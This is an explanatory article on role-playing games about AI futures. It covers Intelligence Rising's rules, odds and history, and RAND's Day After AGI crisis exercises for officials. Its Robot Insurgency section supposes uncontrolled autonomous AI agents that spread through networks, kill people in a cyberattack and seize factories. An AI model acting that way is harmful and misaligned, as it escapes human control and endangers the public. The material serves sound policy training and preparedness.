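# Role-playing games about AI futures: training decision makers and refining scenarios

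## What AI scenario role-playing games are and where they came from

In an AI scenario role-playing game, people play governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems, and act out how advanced AI might develop or how leaders might handle a crisis it causes. Organisers run these games to train people who may face such decisions and to find errors and gaps in written scenarios and plans.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game in Cambridge in which three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Each turn in such games represents one or two years. Players negotiate, commit to public and secret actions, and then hear how the world has changed. By 2035, unemployment in this game was 17.1%, but a universal basic income and other social services kept most people content. China was preparing to send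 the first 10,000 citizens to a small city on Mars. Several sources had confirmed to the New York Times the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Their confidence that the system was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

### The basic terms

In a role-playing game, people act as assigned decision makers, and each player's outcome depends partly on the others' choices. These games are a type of wargame, an older and broader category that need not involve war. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) defines wargames as "interactive events with human players immersed in scenarios and bound by rules", and includes games about natural disasters and economic cooperation.

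In a tabletop exercise, participants respond to an unfolding situation through discussion, over hours rather than days. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, place it between the decision game and the full-scale wargame. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why, and their answers usually have no further consequences in the game. A full-scale wargame runs for several days, sometimes more than a week, and can take a year or longer to prepare. Intelligence Rising, the strategy game that grew out of the early Cambridge sessions, is a tabletop exercise, and so are the Day After AGI exercises for government officials.

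The facilitator runs the game, plays the rest of the world and often decides the results of moves, which is called adjudication. A facilitator can adjudicate by judgement alone or with written rules, dice or software. In large wargames a separate group, called a white cell, adjudicates instead. The choice of adjudicator and method matters a good deal. In the Cambridge game the facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved, so the game's version of 2035 depended as much on one person's view of the world as on what the three presidents did.

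A debrief follows play, partly for that reason. The facilitator reveals the hidden moves, and participants review their decisions, say what surprised them and object to results they found implausible. Edward Parson, a Harvard policy scholar who studied such exercises for use on climate change, treated the debrief as a safeguard. In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), he warned that these exercises are vivid and that people come away too confident in what they think they learned.

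### Scenario, game and forecast

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one. Because one person or team writes it, the author decides what every government and company does, including how each responds to the others. No character will consider an option that the author has overlooked.

A game takes that control away. By the criteria Parson collected from earlier writers, an exercise is a game when rules guide the participants' choices, outcomes follow from decisions made separately, and each team plans without knowing the others' plans. The economist Thomas Schelling valued games for turning up things that no participant would have thought of alone. Parson retells Schelling's example of a crisis exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. During play, a military planner realised that Tehran held about ten times as much usable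 jet fuel as anyone had assumed, because households there cooked with kerosene, which can substitute for jet fuel. An author working alone could have known this, but would have needed a reason to think about fuel in Tehran.

Each form provides material for the other. Most games open with a short scenario, which *Policy Games for Strategic Management* (Duke and Geurts, 2004) describes as the story line that puts all participants on an equal footing at the start. A finished run (one playing of a game with one group) also produces a story that somebody can write up.

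A probability forecast differs from both because it attaches a number to an event, and anyone can score that number once the outcome is known. A run yields no such number. Even a very small game, with three players, four turns and two options per player per turn, can go 4,096 ways, and one run follows only one of them. Parson likewise argued that real exercises are tiny samples of very complicated events. The Hoover Institution also holds that wargames cannot predict what will happen in a crisis, though they can show why and how a particular outcome came about.

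Not everyone accepts this limit. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, recommended using role-players' decisions directly as forecasts of what the real parties would decide. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) had in mind questions such as how competitors will respond to a price cut, with role-players who resemble the people they represent and a set-up that matches the real situation. He and Kesten Green later tested the idea in experiments on real conflicts. Forecasting a decision of that kind is very different from forecasting the state of the world in 2035, and evidence that role-playing works for such decisions does not show that it works for the broader question. Avin and colleagues define a role-play game as a way "to predict a possible future". That wording blurs the difference between a scenario, which describes a possible future, and a forecast, which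 makes a prediction.

### When role-play is worth using

Games take a lot of experts' time, so it makes sense to ask first whether a model or a committee would do. Avin and colleagues took five conditions that favour a game from the literature. Three come from Parson: key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, those parties' options are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The other two, from Armstrong, are that people expect large changes and that the decision makers are in conflict.

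AI development meets the condition about interacting decisions most clearly. According to Parson, an analyst can project other actors' reactions without thinking about strategy when those actors are numerous and respond through markets, but not when they are few and large and make distinct strategic choices. For example, nobody can assess an American carbon tax without considering what the oil exporters will do. Advanced AI also involves a few large actors, and Intelligence Rising typically represents it with two states and two technology companies.

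The options are also poorly known. Avin and colleagues call it an open research question which organisations will matter for the future of AI, and their players tried moves as varied as breaking up technology companies, poaching each other's researchers and interfering with the supply of AI hardware. This is a problem for game designers too, because if nobody has a good list of the options, a fixed menu of moves may leave out the one that matters.

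AI governance meets the condition about many organisations better than the games do. It would involve ministries, armed forces, regulators and international bodies, but a typical game has one or two players represent a whole government, which removes most of its internal friction. Parson's answer was that participants must normally have real expertise or authority in the matter, because they know how their organisations behave. In the early AI games, many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but fewer knew what the head of an AI laboratory does from day to day.

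The argument for using games when people expect large changes is that forecasters can predict small ones without a game, by extrapolating from the past. Experts and others disagree about whether AI will bring large changes within a few years. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game assumes fairly rapid progress, partly to make it engaging and partly because role-play works best for exploring large effects. The design therefore assumes the large changes that would justify using a game, and a reader who expects slow progress has less reason to find the method suitable.

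Conflict is easy to find between the United States and China and among the companies. The designers added more by making AI researchers a scarce resource that the teams compete for. That is a reasonable way to represent a real shortage, but some of the rivalry in play could come from the game's rules rather than the situation it represents.

Meeting the conditions mainly shows that the usual methods will struggle, for reasons Parson explained. Whoever builds a formal model has to settle most of the questions before running it. Official expert panels tend to avoid guessing what a particular government would do, because the guess is likely to offend someone in the room. Parson also saw that the failure of ordinary methods isn't enough to justify games, since it would equally support consulting oracles and fortune-tellers, so the case for games has to rest on what they produce.

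### Research games and teaching games

What a game should produce depends on its purpose. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs the Center for Gaming at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, sorted the games that inform policy into four kinds in work published in 2020, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may evolve. One about AI might bring chip engineers and trade officials together to play out a new export ban. Alternative conditions games are used to compare decisions made in different settings. The organiser could run the same crisis twice, once with the dangerous AI system controlled by a company and once with it controlled by an army. In innovation games, participants look for options that break with current practice, such as a way for two rival states to check each other's data centres.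 In evaluation games, observers judge what participants do against a standard. For example, a ministry might follow its own playbook (a response plan prepared before a crisis) while observers note where the ministry falls short.

All four collect information. Teaching is a separate purpose and calls for a different design. Suppose an organiser wants officials to learn that a race between companies weakens safety testing. The organiser can write a rule under which every skipped test raises the chance of an accident, and each group will learn the lesson in an afternoon. But the accidents are not evidence about real races, because the organiser built them into the game. To find out whether companies under pressure would skip tests, the organiser must leave that choice open and accept whatever the players do. Some groups will then test carefully, and the officials in those groups will not learn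 the intended lesson.

Bartels described the same trade-off in an essay on games in military education. Some classroom games last only ten or fifteen minutes, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to betray the other. The instructor designs the entire game world and sets tight rules, so students learn what the instructor meant them to learn. Open role-play lets experienced people teach each other far more, but they can also teach each other mistakes, which play then reinforces, so an instructor has to correct them in a discussion afterward.

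Scripting a lesson into a game is only legitimate if the lesson is true. The main objection to using games to instruct decision makers in Parson's chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (1996) is that the designer has to assume the lesson is true, important and lasting, and that other factors, which the players may understand better, will not outweigh it in practice. That is a strong assumption even for a well-studied problem like a bank run, and much stronger for AGI, which nobody has yet had to govern.

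Organisers may also want a game to persuade. Rubel (2019), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, observes that a game built to validate an idea leaders favour will do so whether or not the idea has merit. Parson cites rigged Japanese naval wargames that misled senior commanders into authorising the attack on Midway in 1942.

Avin and colleagues wanted their game both to train professionals and to explore possible futures. One design can do some of each if whoever reads the results tracks which events the players chose and which came from the rules or the facilitator.

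### From Prussian wargames to the first AI role-play

Avin and colleagues trace serious role-play to the wargames that Prussia developed in the late 18th century to teach strategy safely. Two sides fought over a defined territory on a board. Spenser Wilkinson, whose *Essays on the War Game* appeared in 1887, championed the practice in the British army.

Advocates of gaming as a source of new ideas usually point to the US Naval War College between the world wars. Its games helped shape the tactics the navy later used in the Pacific, and according to Rubel, an insight from play led planners to a strategy of advancing step by step through the Japanese-held islands. He adds that the games did not predict the war, and that officers with authority still had to decide to act on the results. Bartels attributes the new ideas to repeated play over many years, with staff varying the set-up and analysing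 the results between runs.

During the Cold War, wargames expanded from troop movements to government decisions. RAND has made tabletop wargames for Pentagon policymakers since the 1950s, as The Washington Times (2020) reports, and in the 1960s analysts gamed nuclear catastrophes. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* recounts that senior American officers used role-play during the Vietnam War to test the bombing of North Vietnam. In the exercise, not bombing produced better results than either limited or full-scale bombing, but the administration ignored this finding. Enthusiasm for such exercises came and went. Parson lists complaints critics had made since the 1960s, including excessive claims, arbitrary assumptions, poor documentation and a lack of peer review.

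Written scenarios have a separate history that also involves RAND. Herman Kahn, a strategist there, pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell used scenarios in its planning and came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. Accounts of the case in the 1980s spread the technique through the business world. Kahn and the planners at Shell asked what could plausibly happen and prepared for several possibilities, without claiming to know which would come true.

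Role-play was applied to AI late. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, tried out what Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as the initial version of an AI strategy role-play. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey that first appeared in 2019, Avin (2024) wrote that he knew of no wargaming exercises on long-term AI futures, only on nearer-term subjects such as self-driving cars. He presumably meant formal exercises, since he had already been running informal ones for some time.

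Over two years, the organisers held more than 30 of those early sessions, with between 3 and 70 participants each. The sessions had almost no rules. Players usually chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for. This freedom let the organisers cover many futures, but the resulting stories were hard to compare. In September 2019, a design workshop in Oxford introduced fixed teams, a limit on actions and a chart of AI advances for the players to work through.

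## How a multi-hour strategy game works, turn by turn

The fixed teams, the limit on actions and the chart of AI advances from the 2019 workshop are still the core of Intelligence Rising. A standard session takes about four hours and each turn covers two years, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues usually ran sessions with 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

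### What the teams have and what they want

Each team has four scores, and the players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, lists what each score is for. Players use soft power to shape public narratives, attract researchers and get laws passed, and hard power for military action. They use cyber power to hack other teams and defend against them. The fourth score, budget, pays for hiring and for raising the other three.

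Every team also holds units of AI talent, which represent researchers along with the data and computing power they need. A team must assign all its units each turn, in public or in secret. It can put them into basic research or into developing products and capabilities.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which AI advances a team must reach before others become available. In the online version, the tree has one lane for language and models of the world and another for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. A team that completes the first-level card "General Language Model" gains a unit of talent. It can then build a text-completion product, which adds a point of budget, or a capability called Automated Propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. Because research brings in talent and talent speeds up research, a team that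 gets ahead early can pull further ahead.

The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Teams can reach it through either AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS). AGI in this game means a system that acts in pursuit of goals. CAIS is an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, in which many specialised systems together do the work that people expect of AGI.

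New applications also bring "concerns", the designers' word for harmful side effects such as misinformation or mass unemployment. Players can use actions to reduce them, and unaddressed concerns lower a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. The rules are therefore part of the reason when government players fall behind.

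A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS, or if it keeps one of its scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if any team develops a transformative system without enough safety measures. The briefing lists no victory that all four teams can share.

### From negotiation to world update

The turn described here combines example actions from different games in the designers' 2025 paper. Suppose the players are on their third turn and global stability has fallen to 5.

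The players begin by negotiating. Those playing China and Tencent often sit at the same table and plan together without being told to. The American players try to talk Alphabet into a joint strategy, while Alphabet's players try to convince both governments that AI safety matters. Teams can sign agreements at this stage and can also break them. In one of the paper's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the frontier before all the safety research is done, but secretly keeps advancing it.

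Each team then commits to two policy actions, at least one of them public, and describes them in its own words. China announces an investment in semiconductor manufacturing and secretly launches an operation to break into Alphabet, monitor its research and copy what it finds. The United States offers more visas to AI researchers and tries to nationalise Alphabet. Tencent creates university scholarships and recruits through its video games, and Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa. Each company has one action left, which it might well use to hire away the other's researchers.

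The limit of two actions is deliberate and creates what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "attention economy". A government that uses one action on recruiting and the other on a rival has none left for unemployment or misinformation, however worried its players are.

The teams also assign their talent. In this example, Alphabet has six units of talent and publicly puts three on the next language technology and secretly puts three on another project.

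No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the actions together. Alphabet therefore has to decide whether to spend one of its two actions on cyber defence before it knows whether an attack is coming.

The facilitator might grant the visas without a roll and give the United States another unit of talent. Nationalising Alphabet is harder because facilitators typically require an extra check, either on internal stability, to represent opposition in Congress, or on soft power against the company, to represent its legal challenge. The designers report that players find full nationalisation acceptable in China but not in the West. The extra American checks reflect the same view of the two countries, so the game is weak evidence of how easily either government could take over a company in reality.

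China's cyber operation is secret, so the facilitator tells only the Chinese team whether it worked. Alphabet's players may not learn of the theft until two turns later, when China deploys a system suspiciously similar to Alphabet's.

Finally, the facilitator tells everyone how the world has changed, adjusts the scores and introduces any new concerns. Every second turn includes an American presidential election, which the facilitator settles with a die roll, taking account of unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy. Each turn takes about half an hour, and a session has four to six turns.

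### What the dice do

In the 2020 version that Avin and colleagues describe, each unit of talent on a project adds one die to the roll. They do not say what counts as a success, but in the players' briefing, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice and a five or a six counts as a success.

A die that succeeds only on a six fails five times in six, so three dice all fail with probability (5/6)³, or 58%. If one success is enough, the roll succeeds 42% of the time.

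| Dice rolled | Success on a 6 only (illustrative) | Success on a 5 or 6 (players' briefing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 31% | 56% |
| 3 | 42% | 70% |
| 6 | 67% | 91% |

Rolling three dice under the more generous rule gives slightly better odds than rolling six under the stricter one. The designers' choice of threshold, which players have no say in, therefore matters more than doubling a team's research effort.

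The returns from extra dice also shrink quickly. If Alphabet puts all six units on one technology, it succeeds 91% of the time. If it splits them evenly between two projects, each succeeds 70% of the time, and on average it gets 1.4 advances instead of 0.9. The rule rewards teams for running several small projects, one of which can easily be secret. Anyone who thinks real AI progress depends on concentrating computing power in a few huge projects would want a different rule, perhaps one that requires several successes for the hardest advances.

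When one team acts against another, the facilitator can call an opposed check, in which the scores of both sides count. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not give a formula, but in a simple illustrative version, each side rolls one die per point of cyber power and counts fives and sixes as successes, and the attacker needs more successes than the defender. An attacker with three points then has a 33% chance against a defender with three, and an attacker with six has a 63% chance. Players can use an action to pool their cyber power for defence. If the American government and Alphabet have three points each and pool them, an attacker with six succeeds only 38% of the time, which is a large improvement for one action but still leaves the research at serious risk.

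### The defection check and the safety roll

If teams have agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI together, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the players put more effort into verification when they wrote the agreement. This defection check matters most late in the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as optional.

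Agreements with several parties are fragile even when each party is fairly reliable. If each of four signatories has a 90% chance of complying, all four comply 66% of the time. At 80% each, that falls to 41%. The procedure may also add to the cheating, because a player who would never have thought of breaking the treaty may take the facilitator's private question about it as a hint.

Before a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator in almost all games explicitly offers it the choice to delay. If the team deploys, the facilitator rolls to see whether the system is safe. Completed safety research should improve the odds, though facilitators have differed in how they judge the safety of an advanced system.

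More than one team may deploy on the final turn. Each team that deploys rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system had, for illustration, a 75% chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and three would all be safe 42% of the time. For all three to be safe 75% of the time, each would need a 91% chance of being safe.

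Those figures assume that the systems fail independently, since each gets a separate roll. Real developers might rely on the same safety technique, and then their systems would tend to succeed or fail together. If the overlap were complete, three systems would be as safe as one. Separate rolls therefore overstate the danger when several developers share their methods, although they may be realistic if everyone works in secret.

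Combined with the victory conditions, the roll also gives a player who cares only about winning a reason to deploy even when that makes it more likely that everyone loses. If a team's rival is about to deploy a system with a 75% chance of being safe, the team can't win by doing nothing, because either the rival wins or everyone loses. If the team rushes out its own system with the same odds, it wins 56% of the time, assuming that both teams count as winners when both systems are safe, but the chance that everyone loses rises from 25% to 44%.

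Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. The briefing tells players to act as their characters would, and a president who wanted the country to survive would weigh that 44% heavily. But some of the recklessness in the closing minutes of a game could come from players trying to win.

### Who decides what happens

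The quickest way to resolve a move is for the facilitator to decide what happens, and this is the only method that can handle anything a player thinks of. But the facilitator needs to know a great deal, because one person has to judge on the spot how markets, armies, legislatures and research laboratories would respond to moves nobody has made before.

Facilitators have little time to work out the results of each turn. *AGI development role-playing game*, a simplified version of Intelligence Rising that one participant wrote up after playing it, gives the organisers an extra 5 to 10 minutes a round for this, if needed. If four teams each choose two actions and a research allocation, they make twelve decisions per turn. A facilitator would then have 25 to 50 seconds for each decision, before considering how the decisions affect one another.

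Facilitators also bring their own opinions. The three who ran the 43 games in the 2025 paper had helped design the game, and they acknowledge pushing its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They recruited new facilitators through their professional networks. They also differed over how to resolve matters such as the nationalisation of a company, so two groups could make identical choices and get different endings depending on who ran the session.

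Rolling dice takes seconds and produces results that nobody in the room planned. It makes it harder to accuse the facilitator of favouritism, but somebody still decides when to roll and what the odds are. The extra dice checks on American nationalisation, for example, reflect a judgement about American politics. Chance also makes a single run harder to interpret. A good plan with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten, and the players in those games may conclude that the plan was bad.

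Opposed checks take the defender's preparation into account, unlike a plain roll against a fixed number. They take a little longer, and any error in the scores affects the result. For example, if the designers give the United States too little cyber power, it will lose secrets in game after game.

A matrix game gives the players a larger part in the decision. Usually, a player states an action and its intended result, gives reasons why it would work, and hears the other players' reasons why it wouldn't. Somebody then weighs the arguments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe using a table, or matrix, to structure this step, for example by comparing the resources each side has committed. The method brings in knowledge the facilitator lacks, which is valuable when a player has worked in a ministry or a laboratory. But it is slow. Three minutes of argument on each of eight policy actions would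 take 24 minutes of a half-hour turn. It also favours people who argue well, so a confident player may beat a quiet one who has a better plan.

A white cell, or separate panel, frees the facilitator to run the session. It requires more people and preparation, so organisers use one when they need more objectivity or when players might doubt the facilitator's fairness. Specialists on a panel can correct one another's errors but not the assumptions they all share, so a panel recruited from a single professional circle would keep much of the bias it was meant to remove. Some newer wargames have begun to use AI for part of the work.

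Every method requires judgement, but in practice the methods differ in when people exercise it. Designers who use dice and scores make most of their judgements before play, when they have time to check them and outsiders can examine them. A facilitator working alone makes each judgement during play, in under a minute.

### How and why the rules changed

The free-form sessions of 2017 to 2019 depended almost entirely on the facilitator. Players were supposed to be realistic without being too cautious. Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be one the player thought only 10% likely. In some sessions the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the role. For a group of ten, these meetings would take two and a half to five hours, which might be longer than the game itself.

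The first tabletop version, in 2019, fixed the organisations, their powers, the research options and how actions were resolved. According to CSER, these rules made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people participate fully and required less expertise from the facilitator. Eight players had named roles, including each president, each company's chief executive and the heads of the AI laboratories. Information sheets helped players who knew little about these jobs.

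The game's technology tree was still too complicated for many players. As new capabilities multiplied, they chose at random, took the first option that seemed good enough or aimed at one distant technology. Avin and colleagues attributed this partly to the rules, but thought real decision makers might feel just as lost if progress were fast.

The pandemic then forced a move online. Testing began in April 2020, mainly with shared Google slides and the chat service Discord. The designers reduced the tree to its two lanes and added the concerns, the victory conditions and the collective losses. CSER says the later changes, including the simpler research rules, were meant to keep the exercise focused on its main aims and make it easier to evaluate. In-person games resumed in 2022. At first, players sat around a table and used the digital materials on laptops or phones.

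In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which reflects the growing research on how to govern the most advanced AI systems. Government players had often struggled to invent effective regulations, so the tree offers researched policies as a starting point. The disadvantage is that players may choose from these policies without considering others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their study of 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, so the recurring patterns they report come from games under the older rules.

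There is now also an educational board game, but the older forms remain, and CSER lists five versions for different audiences. Two are free-form, one for large groups and the other for training AI researchers and high-level decision makers. A free-form game makes sense for the researchers and decision makers if rules partly replace expertise, because people who already know how a laboratory or a government works need fewer cards listing their options.

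Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity set up in 2022 to oversee the game, has since worked on other subjects. *Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, describes a game they designed with Google DeepMind about how AI may affect science and society. The charity was due to present the game about science in June 2026 at *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), a session at the SXSW London festival, alongside speakers from Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

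### Online play and the problem of length

The designers ran the game both in person and online, and found that players were more engaged and less distracted by email in person. Teammates arguing around a table also came up with more creative actions than those in video chat rooms. Facilitators had trouble following online games because so much happened in parallel calls and private messages. A facilitator who misses a negotiation may resolve the next move wrongly, which could affect the game's results.

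Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless say that the differences did not directly affect the stories that emerged, and they analysed the in-person and online games together. These are facilitators' impressions. Nobody randomly assigned groups to play in person or online, so the in-person groups may have been keener from the start.

The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. A shorter game would be useful because it is hard to gather busy officials for an afternoon. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher said that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work". However, there is an abbreviated game that takes about three hours.

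He gave no further reason, but the structure of the game suggests one. Suppose a team needs one advance at each of the four levels, can attempt one level per turn, and rolls three dice per attempt, succeeding if any die shows a five or six. It has a 25% chance of reaching the top within four turns, 54% within five and 75% within six. Other teams' published breakthroughs would speed this up. Even so, a game that is two turns shorter will much less often reach the point where somebody must decide whether to deploy.

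Designers could speed up the technology to compensate, but players would then have fewer turns to build trust, write a treaty or discover that someone has been cheating. At half an hour per turn, a 90-minute session fits three turns, with no time for an introduction or a debrief. Shortening the turns instead would leave less time for negotiations and for the facilitator's judgements, which are already hurried.

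One player, however, tried both a 1.5-hour AI game and an AI futures wargame of more than six hours, and thought they had "maybe learned approximately as much" from the short one. The formats were fairly similar. In both, the player wished for more trustworthy responses to creative strategies than a facilitator could give when deciding quickly.

This is one person's guess about their own learning, and the longer game may not have been Intelligence Rising. It is still a useful challenge to the designers, who also rely on impressions. A player can learn in the first hour that rivals have their own plans and that good intentions are not enough, but needs a longer game to see an agreement made in one turn fail three turns later. Organisers who mainly want to teach the early lessons have little reason to ask for a whole afternoon, at least until somebody tests both lengths on similar groups.

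### What the game leaves out

The first omission the designers list is small companies. Intelligence Rising concentrates on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but by the time of the 2025 paper, start-ups were leading much of the most innovative work. Start-ups appear in the game only as shocks, when the facilitator announces that an outside company has made an advance. Microsoft became a team mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the designers assumed this partnership would last.

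Gruetzemacher and colleagues also find it hard to model companies that release their models for others to use and modify, such as Mistral in France and Meta in the United States. This omission matters in a race between two companies and two governments, because a treaty among the four would not cover everyone who has the technology if a capable system were free to download. The designers mention a third difficulty, the influence of individuals, citing Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI and his efforts to raise trillions of dollars.

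Parts of the game are easy to update. Axios names OpenAI and DeepSeek among the possible teams, and the designers added rules for computing power after a participant asked for them. But each extra team adds negotiations and gives the facilitator three more decisions to resolve every turn, so the designers keep the cast short partly to finish on time.

The designers also defend it with their experience from the free-form years, when they tried teams that had no advanced AI research and no authority over it. They found that these teams had few options and seldom changed the outcome. That may be true of the world, or it may be a result of the game's design, since players act mainly through research and state power, and a trade union or a smaller country has little of either. Avin and colleagues noted early on that their game showed events from the perspective of powerful actors and neglected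 people on the margins.

The game's rapid AI progress is another simplification. The designers made it faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider that possibility and world politics would still look familiar at the end. They later judged the faster pace surprisingly accurate. Players who expect slower change can say so in the debrief, but they can't slow progress through the technology tree.

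A full-scale wargame could include more of this, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that even that could stay realistic while AI changes so quickly. They think narrower games on specific risks, or a longer matrix game, might be more useful to policymakers.

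## Short crisis exercises for government officials

The RAND Corporation's Day After AGI exercises are narrow games of this kind. Each lasts two hours, less than half as long as an average session of Intelligence Rising, and covers a single crisis that RAND has written in advance. There are usually no rival teams. Ten to 16 participants together play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in an emergency, and respond to the crisis.

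RAND has run these exercises far more often than most organisers run theirs. Rich Girven, who works on them at RAND, reported in 2025 that his team had played nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, or more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per run, that is roughly 700 seats, or 13 or 14 people each time. RAND now says on the page of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI that it has run hundreds of simulations.

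### A committee meeting in two turns

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of AGI are potentially so large, and so uncertain in their details, that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly by legislating ahead of time. They expect policy to develop in response to crises and incidents. Officials can still prepare for a crisis without foreseeing its details, and the exercises are meant to show them what to prepare.

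The exercises can't test this view because they all begin after prevention has failed. The committee never decides whether a company should release the system that causes the crisis. The recommendations therefore focus more on responding to disasters than on preventing them, although RAND asks some groups at the end what could have prevented the crisis.

The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Participants need no preparation, and RAND asks only for light role-play. Each person represents the interests of a post, such as Secretary of State, without being bound by those interests or imitating anyone who has held the post. The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and politics and technology are the same as today except where the script changes them. This way, participants don't need to spend time learning about an invented world.

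In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. Participants ask questions, and the facilitator then leads them through their objectives, the courses of action their fictional staffs proposed, and the likely consequences. They finish with a recommendation to the President. In the second turn, the expert returns with news, which is usually worse, and they repeat the same steps. Finally, the facilitator asks them to judge their first recommendations given what they now know.

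A two-hour exercise leaves little time for any of this. If the briefings and debrief take half an hour, 13 people share the remaining 90 minutes, so each can speak for about seven minutes.

The most important work happens after the exercise. A notetaker records the key judgements that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities participants wished the government had, and the playbooks they wished had already been written. The notes cover both what participants ask for and what the discussion only implies. RAND analysts who watched the exercises then compare notes from several runs and write an after-action report.

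### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a huge cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power supplies, all of which are cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by computers. American intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but can't say who is responsible.

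A week later in the story, the committee meets again and learns that autonomous AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate and have no known motive.

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. By its own count, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials.

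| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Eleven of the 17 officials made up the entire group in the fourth run. In the other three runs, only six of 39 participants had worked in government, and in the third run one official sat with eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Some of the officials were very senior, including former deputy secretaries, but it would be a mistake to read the results as the views of 50 potential members of the real committee.

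#### Why it mattered who did it

Participants in all four runs spent much of the first turn on the question of who had carried out the attack. Smith and colleagues report that the answer changed almost everything about the response, above all China's role in it.

If China had launched the attack, participants regarded it as an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, participants wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately, because both countries would have to lock down their networks before the agents spread further.

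A government can't easily do more than one of these things. It would struggle, for example, to mobilise forces against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask Chinese officials for close cooperation on network security in the same week. Choosing the wrong response first could also undermine the right one later, because Chinese officials who had just faced an American mobilisation would have little reason to trust an American warning about runaway software.

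The choice between confronting China and cooperating with it depends on how likely it is that China, rather than AI agents, was to blame, and on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that confronting China when AI agents were to blame would do 100 units of harm, cooperating with China when it was to blame would do 40, and a correct choice would do none. If *p* is the probability that China was to blame, the expected harm is 100 × (1 − *p*) from confrontation and 40 × *p* from cooperation. Confrontation is the better choice only when *p* is above about 71%. If the two harms are swapped, the threshold falls to about 29%.

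Two committee members who both put the probability at 50% could therefore give the President opposite advice and both be reasoning correctly. Participants asked for a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly, which would help. But unless the evidence was nearly conclusive, they would still have to agree on which mistake would be worse.

In every run, participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. The committee would therefore feel the most pressure to act while it still knew little about whom to act against.

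#### No-regret options

Participants therefore looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, which RAND calls no-regret responses. They proposed strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

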